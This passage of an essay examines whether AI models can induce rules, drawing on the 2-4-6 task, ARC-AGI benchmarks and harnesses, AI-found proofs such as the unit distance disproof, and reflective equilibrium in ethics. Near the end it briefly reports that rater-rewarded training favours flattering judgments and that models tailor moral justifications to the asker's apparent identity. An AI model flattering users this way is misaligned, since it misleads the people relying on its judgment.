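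Training did not teach the general skill, at least in a small model. Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on eight of the rules and tested on the ninth, improved by 31.3 points when the ninth was the very simple rule of making every result negative. When the ninth was any other rule, it gained little or got worse.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *MatheMagic* the model cannot choose its examples, whereas a scientist can choose which experiment to do next. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to find it. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fit. Many people suspected a rule such as "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples like 8, 10, 12. These fit, but the actual rule was any increasing sequence, so such triples could never show that the suspected rule was too narrow. Trying a triple that broke the suspected rule,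 such as 1, 2, 3, would have shown this.

Whether this preference for confirming tests is irrational, as people often say, depends on how the suspected rule relates to the real one. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that confirming tests can refute a suspected rule unless every sequence that fits it also fits the real rule, as in Wason's experiment. For example, if somebody suspects "any increasing sequence" and the real rule is "even numbers increasing by two", then 1, 2, 3 is a confirming test, and the answer "no" refutes the suspicion.

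*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with categories of things, because language models have probably read about the original. In one game, the model sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate). All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is that they are animals. A dog, a trout and an eagle would fit both rules, so a model that suspects "vertebrates" has to test something like an ant, a spider and a snail to discover its mistake. Each model played 100 games, with up to 20 turns per game to test triples or guess the rule.

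OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75 percent of the games and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 68 percent. The best model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41 percent, and the others without such training in 33 to 35 percent. The models without reasoning training mostly made the same mistake as Wason's subjects. Between 66 and 82 percent of their tests were triples they expected to fit, compared with 27.3 percent for GPT-5.2-Chat. Across all 12 models, those that made more confirming tests tended to find fewer rules (a rank correlation of −0.78). Games with more confirming tests were also less likely to be solved, after allowing for differences between models.

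Each model also acted as the experimenter who judges the triples, and some judged badly. But when Bertolazzi and colleagues compared a sample of these judgments with a person's, the mistakes made little difference to whether a model found the rule. The evidence that poor testing causes failure is indirect, because the researchers did not change how any model tested and then measure the result. The rules were ordinary words like "animal" and "food", so these games measure how well a model searches among concepts it already has, not whether it can form a new one.

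### Does a chain of thought help or hurt?

Bertolazzi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jin and colleagues, which found that writing out a chain of thought can make models worse at induction. A plausible reason is that a model doing induction can start from a wrong guess about the rule and use the whole chain to elaborate it, whereas in deduction each sound step follows from the last.

Results from newer models suggest that this is mainly a problem for weak ones. In the category games, the large reasoning models did best, but two small ones, GPT-5-Nano (12 percent) and Qwen3.5-9B (21 percent), did worse than every model without reasoning training. On redefined arithmetic, even the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano did fairly well, getting 65.3 percent right after 512 examples, compared with 47.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. However, these models differ in much more than their chains of thought,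 so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the chains. A test of GPT-6 Astra, described below, offers a cleaner comparison because the same model did better at unfamiliar games when it could reason for longer.

### Finding a rule and acting on it

Hero's Journey, a text game by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can use a rule it has found. A warrior must defeat the guardian of a castle, and only one kind of weapon will work. An unstated rule determines the weapon from the guardian's class and role. For example, rangers may require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, so a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon. The model must work out the rule from accounts of earlier adventures, then travel, buy the weapon and fight in the right order.

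This is one of eight kinds of task. In another, the class determines whether the role sets the weapon's size or its color. In a third, one particular role overrides everything else. In four of the eight, the hidden element is a step in the procedure, such as a ritual the warrior must perform before going to the armory, rather than a weapon. The accounts always contain enough information to determine the intended rule, which avoids the ambiguity *MatheMagic* has when there are few examples.

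A model could also succeed by trying one weapon after another, so its score is higher when it needs fewer attempts. If trying everything would take n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is (n/t − 1)/(n − 1). With nine possible attempts, success on the first scores 1, on the second 0.44 and on the ninth 0. Zheng and colleagues multiply the average efficiency by the share of games won. They also ask the model to state the rule, and a second model grades the statement.

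Seven people tried one version of each task. They beat the strongest of six models by an average of 13 percent on efficient success and 30 percent on stating the rule. The GPT models came close to people on some of the weapon tasks, while most models had more trouble with hidden steps. The human sample is too small for a precise comparison, and the models were mid-sized, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash.

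Some of the success came from induction. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B too few accounts to determine the rule, scores on most tasks were lower. Scores rose until there were enough accounts, then leveled off on four of the tasks even when the researchers doubled the number. If the models had just benefited from more text, those scores should have kept rising. Replacing words like "berserker" with invented ones also hardly changed the scores.

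On other tasks the models seem to have copied. In the task where the class decides what the role controls, scores were highest with an incomplete set of accounts and fell as the set became complete. A model picking at random among the weapons it had read about would produce this pattern, because a short list that includes the right weapon makes a lucky guess more likely. Some models, especially Gemini, also won efficiently while stating the rule wrongly. A network can follow a rule it cannot describe, but people who could not state the rule generally did badly.

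A model could identify the right weapon and still fail to buy it and win. GPT-5.4-mini scored 10 points higher on weapons and 27 points higher on hidden steps when it only had to name the answer than when it had to play the game.

### A city known only by its distances

All of these tests put the examples together in one prompt or one game, but Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, scattered them over a model's training data. They fine-tuned a language model on statements of the distances between known cities and a city called City 50337, whose real name was never given. Afterward, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or a written chain of thought.

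A few distances are enough to identify a city. A city about 340 kilometers from London lies somewhere on a circle around London. If it is also about 880 kilometers from Berlin, it must be at one of the two points where the circles around London and Berlin cross. A third distance, about 1,050 kilometers from Madrid, leaves only Paris. The model could make correct predictions without reasoning this way if it treated the code name like "Paris", because the distances from Paris that it already knows fit every statement.

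On that explanation, the model has recognized a familiar city from scattered clues. In another experiment, the training data contained only pairs of numbers, x and f(x), and the model could afterward write a definition of f and calculate its inverse. This is closer to rule induction, although the functions were fairly simple. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, particularly when smaller models have to learn complex structures. Still, simple retrieval of stored text cannot explain how the model could state a rule that appeared in none of its training examples.

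### Grid puzzles

The best-known tests of rule induction are the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and its successors. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. An ARC task shows a few pairs of small colored grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. For example, the rule might turn red cells green only if they are inside a hollow yellow rectangle.

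Every task has its own rule, so memorizing the rules of published tasks should not help with new ones. Chollet built the rules from concepts that people acquire early in life, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry, and each task combines these concepts in a new way.

There are now three versions, run by the ARC Prize Foundation.

- ARC-AGI-1 is the original set. In 2024 the best program in the foundation's contest solved about 54 percent of a hidden set of tasks. An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then solved 76 percent of a similar set, and 88 percent when it could reason for longer.
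- ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes it as easy for humans and harder for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people can solve all of its tasks without training. The best program in the 2025 contest solved 24 percent.
- ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games instead of grid pairs. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of passive intelligence, while the third requires a system to adapt to an environment that responds to its actions.

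### Correct grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues, in Melanie Mitchell's group, measured how often models reach correct grids through shortcuts such as sorting shapes by color code. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". They compared the models' grids and stated rules with those from people in an earlier study.

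With access to Python, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6 percent of the grids right, slightly more than people, who got 73 percent. But about 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended concept or did not fit the examples. The share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lower for Claude Sonnet 4 (19 percent) and people (7 percent). Models more often wrote about cells, rows and values, while people more often wrote about objects and shapes. In more than 90 percent of the cases the team examined, the grid agreed with the stated rule, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models reached their answers.

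The difference between o3 and people could be smaller than it looks. For about 19 percent of the grids that people got right, the rule was missing or too unclear to judge. If shortcuts were behind all of these, which is unlikely, the human figure for shortcuts would be about 26 percent. People also saw colored pictures, while the models received digits, so people could not take shortcuts based on the digits. Nobody has tested whether they would if given digits too.

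When given pictures, o3 stated an intended rule for 40.0 percent of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent, so it often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer. A single score can therefore overstate how well a model grasps a concept in one format and understate it in another.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *CONCEPTARC AT SCALE*, also tested for shortcuts, generating 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three example pairs and ten test grids. A shortcut may work on one grid by luck but should fail on some of the others. The best model they tested, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

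The model solved all ten grids in more puzzles than it would have if its chance on every grid were the same 63.5 percent, which would give only about 1 percent of puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). So it seems to have had a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial or unreliable one for many others. It did best on finding the center (83 percent) and worst on counting (33 percent) and judging whether things are the same (36 percent).

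Three examples may be too few for some systems to find a complete rule. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the example pairs. With three pairs per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2 percent of the puzzles, and with 24 pairs it did so in 58 percent. The network learned by changing its weights, so the result may not apply to models that read the examples in a prompt.

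Qwen3.5-27B tended to produce similar internal values for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, even when the scenes and rules were different. The values for two puzzles with the same operation were closer than those for two with different operations in 73 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual features barely lowered this figure. The model therefore represents something more abstract than the look of the grids, but the researchers have not shown that it uses this information to solve the puzzles. They also tested only open models, which do much worse on such puzzles than the best commercial ones.

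### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of actions it may take. It gets no rules, no list of objects and no stated goal. It has to act, see what changes, work out how the game works and how to win, and then plan. Each game has several levels. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that they "can't be memorized".

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100 percent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored only 48 percent on the public games.

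When the test came out in March 2026, the best verified score on the hidden games was 0.51 percent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a different harness. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. It described the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

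The small number of actions is good evidence of induction. A player who tries things at random may eventually finish a level, but will need far more moves than one who has understood it. A wrong rule is also more likely to fail in a game than on a single grid, because it has to predict the results of a series of moves. However, these new games may still share conventions with the many games that models have read about, and human testers know such conventions too.

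### What the gap between harnesses means

The two harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning. When the game record gets too long, the adapter summarizes it so that the model can continue.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
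|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |

Astra did much better with the standard harness when it could reason for longer before each move, but the amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter. This may be because the standard harness forces the model to work out much of the game again on every move, and extra reasoning partly makes up for the information it has lost. At maximum effort, the test cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $17,000 with the adapter, because the model did not have to repeat its work with the adapter.

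OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger gap.

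The adapter gives the model a memory but no information about the game. The model still has to find the rules itself, so the score of 99.9 percent is a fair measure of whether it can. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and someone relying on written notes after every move would probably do worse too. The score of 62.7 percent measures how well the model can pass on what it has learned in notes, which is also important. If Astra had written down the complete rules of each game, losing its private reasoning should have mattered less.

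Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan moves. They report scores of 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, although they gave games that scored below 80 a second run and counted the better score. Because the harness supplies the method of forming and testing hypotheses, the result shows that a model with a harness can find the rules, but not that the model would have used this method on its own. By September, Astra was writing down rules for itself without a harness that required it.

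Different harnesses make companies' models harder to compare. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet still accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use and nobody developed for this test. He asks companies to report the settings and the cost clearly.

### Scores at the end of 2026

By November 2026, the best commercial models scored close to the maximum on all three tests. The table combines scores from the ARC Prize foundation's own list, *Results*, with standard-harness scores from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

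| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, as listed (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 70.3 (Astra) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

The listed ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini match those Faisal gives for provider adapters. With the standard harness, the ranking changes and Claude comes first. The listed scores are also now too close to 100 percent to be much use for judging which model is better at finding rules.

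High scores on the grid puzzles may still depend partly on a familiar format. In preliminary experiments, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had adapted to the digits that usually represent colors in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Nobody has published a comparison between the answers and the stated rules of the models in this table, so the share of their correct answers that comes from shortcuts is unknown.

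The foundation also runs a contest for programs that work offline on limited hardware. According to Faisal, the foundation announced on December 4, 2026, that four teams had passed its target of 85 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent.

One highly ranked entry, described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), learns during a game without any change to its weights. It uses an open Qwen model that tests its ideas about the game a few actions at a time. The model records in files the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out, and can reread them when its earlier text no longer fits in the prompt. Wason's subjects often failed to collect ruled-out rules. The system scored 75.56 percent on the contest's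 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so it is unclear how much the written rules contributed.

Each of these puzzles and games has a rule that its designers know and that people can find fairly quickly. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, because tasks that only require applying known ideas no longer separate the best models from people.

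## What do new theorems show?

An open problem has no known answer for a model to have memorized, although the model may have memorized every tool the solution needs. AI systems had solved few such problems before 2026. In January, two people used GPT-5.2 and another system to solve one of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* calls this the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. By September, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

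Many of the new proofs exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. New proofs can use known theorems from Lean's shared library. Lean may verify a different theorem from the one intended, so people still have to read the formal statement (Gasarch, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026). In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction, while several without Lean proofs had (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

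### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five points allow at most seven such pairs. For large n, Erdős used a square grid. If the spacing is 1/5, each point far enough from the edge has 12 neighbors at distance 1, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 neighbors. With a well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

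In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified proof and comments from nine mathematicians.

The points of Erdős's grid are multiples of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has size 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. Erdős got more of these differences by using more prime numbers in a larger grid. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, called number fields. The integers of such a field form a grid in a space made up of f planes, where f can be as large as one likes. The construction takes the grid points within a fixed distance of the center in every plane and projects them onto one plane. In the fields the model chose, a number that has size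 1 in one plane has size 1 in all of them. Adding it to a point therefore moves the point exactly one unit in each plane, and enough points stay within the fixed distance.

Suppose the region contains n = A^f points, and each has about B^f neighbors at distance 1. The number of pairs is then about (AB)^f, which equals n^(1 + log B/log A). If A is 1,000 and B is 2, the exponent is 1.1, however large f becomes, so the conjecture fails. The actual values of A and B in the simplified proof give a smaller exponent, which exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, also proved a version with an exponent of 1.014.

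Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. A 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides suitable fields of unlimited size, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a counting argument similar to the one that produces the numbers of size 1. The new step was to let the fields grow. Sawin explains that experts had little reason to try this because, in any single field, ever larger grids give the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size and made no progress. He had also considered larger fields but found them "very scary".

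The model found the proof in one attempt without human help. People checked it, used OpenAI's Codex to improve the writing, and then simplified the mathematics. For example, the original proof used several primes, but Sawin noticed that one is enough.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. A hint of k bits would count for about 2^k, since an expert without it could try all hints of that length. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to use larger and larger fields with small primes. Gowers guesses that this list is fairly short, and shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture. A later result supports his guess. According to Understanding AI, the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture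 after a small hint.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, we assign one of k colors to each variable. Each constraint links two variables, and for each color of the first, exactly one color of the second satisfies the constraint. If some coloring satisfies every constraint, we can easily find one by picking a color for one variable, following the constraints to the others, and starting again with another color if that fails.

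In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some coloring satisfies nearly all the constraints, say 99 percent, from games in which no coloring satisfies more than 1 percent. NP-hard means that a fast method would also solve a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, if the conjecture is true, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard for many optimization problems.

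OpenAI released a proof on October 6, 2026, with a version in Lean. Proofs of this kind usually replace each variable with a long table that encodes its color. A test that reads only a few entries must then accept valid tables, which encode a color, and reject tables that encode none. Much depends on the choice of code. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the new code hides the color in a much larger space, and the test adds random noise. The noise rarely changes the color that a valid table gives, but it does affect invalid tables built from sufficiently complex linear formulas. An earlier theorem then applies unchanged.

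Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote to her husband, Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the existing long code or short code. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI, and she still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. She formed these impressions in one evening, but she knows the earlier attempts well, and Xie also classes the code as new.

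People contributed the question and more than twenty years of partial results, including the theorem that the model's proof uses. They were also making progress themselves. In September, after hearing rumors about OpenAI, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students published a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Like the model's proof, theirs uses a new error-correcting code, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

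### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to use as evidence, although it is the most famous of these results. If it is true, the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by no more than about √n, apart from slowly growing factors. The estimate treats each whole number x as prime with probability 1/ln x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

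Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026, that he had found a proof with Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

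According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided much of the search, moving it from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. We know that the theorem is true, but until somebody extracts the ideas from the code, we can't tell how new they are or how much of the credit belongs to the model.

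### How many attempts failed?

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, warns that the unit distance result does not show how often AI gave a wrong proof. The October release gives a better idea of the failure rate. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. It published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 percent. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others, according to Huxiu.

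A company has less room to select favorable results when someone else chooses the problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that in February OpenAI solved five of ten research problems from different fields, each of which had taken its author weeks or months. Experts reviewed the model's output and asked it to expand some answers, but did not suggest proof strategies.

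To find a long proof, a model must be good at choosing steps, even if, as skeptics can argue, it makes many attempts by recombining stored techniques and a checker discards the failures. The checker can only keep a correct proof if the model writes one reasonably often. A proof with 1,000 steps and just two plausible choices at each would have about 10³⁰¹ versions, far too many to try. For the unit distance problem, Understanding AI cites a chart from OpenAI in which the model succeeded in about half of its runs at the largest budget. At that rate, it needs two attempts on average, so discarding failures explains very little of this success.

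Filtering probably matters more for the October results, since the model made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten. But most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is a modest amount of search for a research problem.

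Luck is also unlikely to explain why two companies succeeded with the same problem. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released one later that day (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The conjecture says that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the similar-looking determinant. The two proofs give different lower bounds, so they probably use different arguments.

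### Recombination and new ideas

The other half of the skeptical argument, that models recombine stored techniques, has more support. Xie used AI to compare the proofs for 38 prominent problems in the October release with earlier work. Eleven of the verdicts are simply "new", nine are "combination" and one is "incremental". The other 17 are mixed or qualified, so Xie gives no totals. The verdicts are provisional, and "new" can describe a construction whose parts are all classical.

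The proofs often used an established theorem in a new setting. For example, the proof that Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, is not amenable uses a 1983 theorem that provides a sufficiently smooth map of an infinite-dimensional ball that moves every point by at least some fixed distance. Some manuscripts also used methods close to earlier work without citing it. For a result about charged particles, the earlier work is named six times in the summary of the model's reasoning but never in the paper. The mentions in the summary are direct evidence that the model drew on known methods.

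The model's results on the Kakeya problem differ in how new their methods are. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. The model's three-dimensional argument assumes that the desired bound fails, treats the best possible exponent as a function, and differentiates it. The derivatives determine what an extreme counterexample would look like, and an inequality from information theory rules it out. Xie considers this combination of known tools close to new, and identifies an earlier paper that the manuscript should have cited. The model also proved that a Kakeya set in four dimensions must have full dimension, and Xie considers the framework of that proof new.

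The unit distance proof fits the skeptical account fairly well, because experts recognize nearly all of its parts. Wood believes the same experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, if somebody had asked them to look. The code in the Unique Games proof fits less well, because the model had to design an object with a combination of properties that no known code had.

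Human mathematicians would fail a test of reasoning that excluded recombining known ideas. They had already used the Golod–Shafarevich fields to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, and nobody took this as a sign that they could not reason. Daniel Litt compares the unit distance proof to two celebrated human proofs, Dvir's of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's of the sensitivity conjecture. Both are short and clever, and both solved problems that had seemed to need much more elaborate arguments. A stricter test would require a new general theory. Xie found nothing in the 38 proofs comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two theories that reorganized large parts of modern mathematics, but very few mathematicians have created anything like that either.

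Recombination at this level is also a form of abstraction. To use a theorem about maps of a ball in a proof about a group, the solver must construct something in the new setting that meets the theorem's conditions. Approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati describes it, could explain how a model finds the theorem, but it less easily explains how the model builds the connection. The new tools can also help prove other results. Xie describes a follow-up proof that uses a lemma from a result about three-layer circuits to obtain a bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

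### Systems built around search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies much more explicitly on search. A person first turns the problem into code with a score to maximize or minimize. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the system keeps those that improve the score. In November 2025, four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, published a study of its performance on 67 problems. Understanding AI reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the published results in some cases, but people had to set up each problem and turn the output into usable mathematics.

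This method fits the skeptical account best because it relies heavily on the score to tell good ideas from bad ones. It also works only when there is something to score. Understanding AI compares AlphaEvolve's optimization to the unit distance counterexample, but a search that scored arrangements of manageable size would probably have missed the counterexample. One arrangement built in a similar way has 5,916 unit distances among 1,345 points, while Erdős's grid has 7,632 among only 1,296 points. The new construction is better only for much larger numbers of points, so the model had to find it by reasoning about the general case.

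### Proving and conjecturing

Nearly all of these successes began with a statement that a person had written. Proving such a statement is mostly deduction, whereas rule induction is closer to how mathematicians notice a pattern and conjecture that it always holds. Litt points out that the best autonomous results have come from working through lists of existing problems, while human mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity.

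There is less evidence that models can make good conjectures. eWeek reports that GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for certain interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Physicists had assumed for decades that these interactions were impossible, and researchers at Harvard and Cambridge verified the formula. This is closer to induction than the proofs are, because the model had to come up with the formula itself.

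Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found another result while trying. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Nobody had asked for that result, so Claude must have recognized that it was worth reporting. However, people had chosen the problem it was working on.

Models also have to make smaller conjectures while looking for a proof. Arul Shankar, who read OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem, says that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. Then, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", it reached the crucial idea and worked methodically towards the proof. It had guessed that a helpful statement might be true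 before it could prove it.

Gowers predicts that AI will soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The gluon formula and Claude's unplanned result are single successes. Unlike the October release, neither comes with a count of the guesses that turned out to be false or uninteresting.

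## Is ethics a subject in which rules can be induced from examples?

A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game might also be able to work out moral principles from a large number of moral judgments. This transfer argument has three premises:

1. Models can abstract a structure from examples and apply it to new cases.
2. Moral judgments have a structure that examples reveal.
3. Training steers models towards that structure, and not just towards whatever people approve of.

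If all three are true, a model with enough examples should be able to reason well about moral questions it has never seen.

Success in mathematics supports only the first premise. GPT-6 Astra could find the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games because the designers had put rules there, and winning a level was evidence that it was finding them. Its success doesn't show whether moral judgments follow rules, which philosophers have long disputed, or what a model learns from training on moral questions. If people rate the answers, for example, a flattering judgment earns as much reward as a sound one that the raters like equally well. This is a concern because research summarized in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

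### Judgments as data

Philosophers often treat moral judgments somewhat as scientists treat observations. The approach goes back to Nelson Goodman, who asked in 1955 what justifies the rules of deduction and induction. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he answered that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with our judgments about particular inferences. If a rule and a judgment conflict, we can change either one.

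John Rawls applied this idea to ethics in 1971 and called it reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people start from considered judgments, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that explain these judgments and extend to new cases, and adjust the judgments and principles until they agree. For example, somebody might believe that lying is always wrong, but also that it would be right to lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. They can add an exception to the principle, or keep the principle and accept that even this lie is wrong.

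In narrow reflective equilibrium, people fit principles to their initial judgments and revise only the few that don't fit. This is close to inducing a rule from slightly unreliable examples. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields, and may give up any of their initial judgments. The hidden-rule tasks that researchers give to models have no equivalent, since in redefined arithmetic, for instance, no argument could show that one of the examples was wrong.

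Critics such as Stephen Stich reject Goodman's test of good reasoning because judgments and principles can agree and still be mistaken. For example, a gambler may judge that a coin is due to land tails after five heads, and also accept a general rule that supports this judgment. Defenders of the wide version can reply that the gambler should have considered probability theory. But in ethics the theories are disputed, and people who start from different judgments may end up with different principles. The method is also vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, propose a formal model and note that there had been almost no earlier attempts to develop one, so developers have no established procedure to build into a model's training.

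### Duties that conflict

Even if moral judgments have a structure, that structure may not be a single rule. In an example from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

W. D. Ross (1930) could explain these reversals by saying that we have several basic duties, such as gratitude and keeping promises, which always count for something but can conflict. The broken promise counts against the action in all three versions of the story, while the other considerations change. Ross did not think anyone could usefully state principles without exceptions for what to do overall. If he was right, examples could reveal the list of duties but not a formula for weighing them. A model could still estimate the weights from many judgments,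 but its estimates would only be as good as those judgments.

### Can anyone write the rules down?

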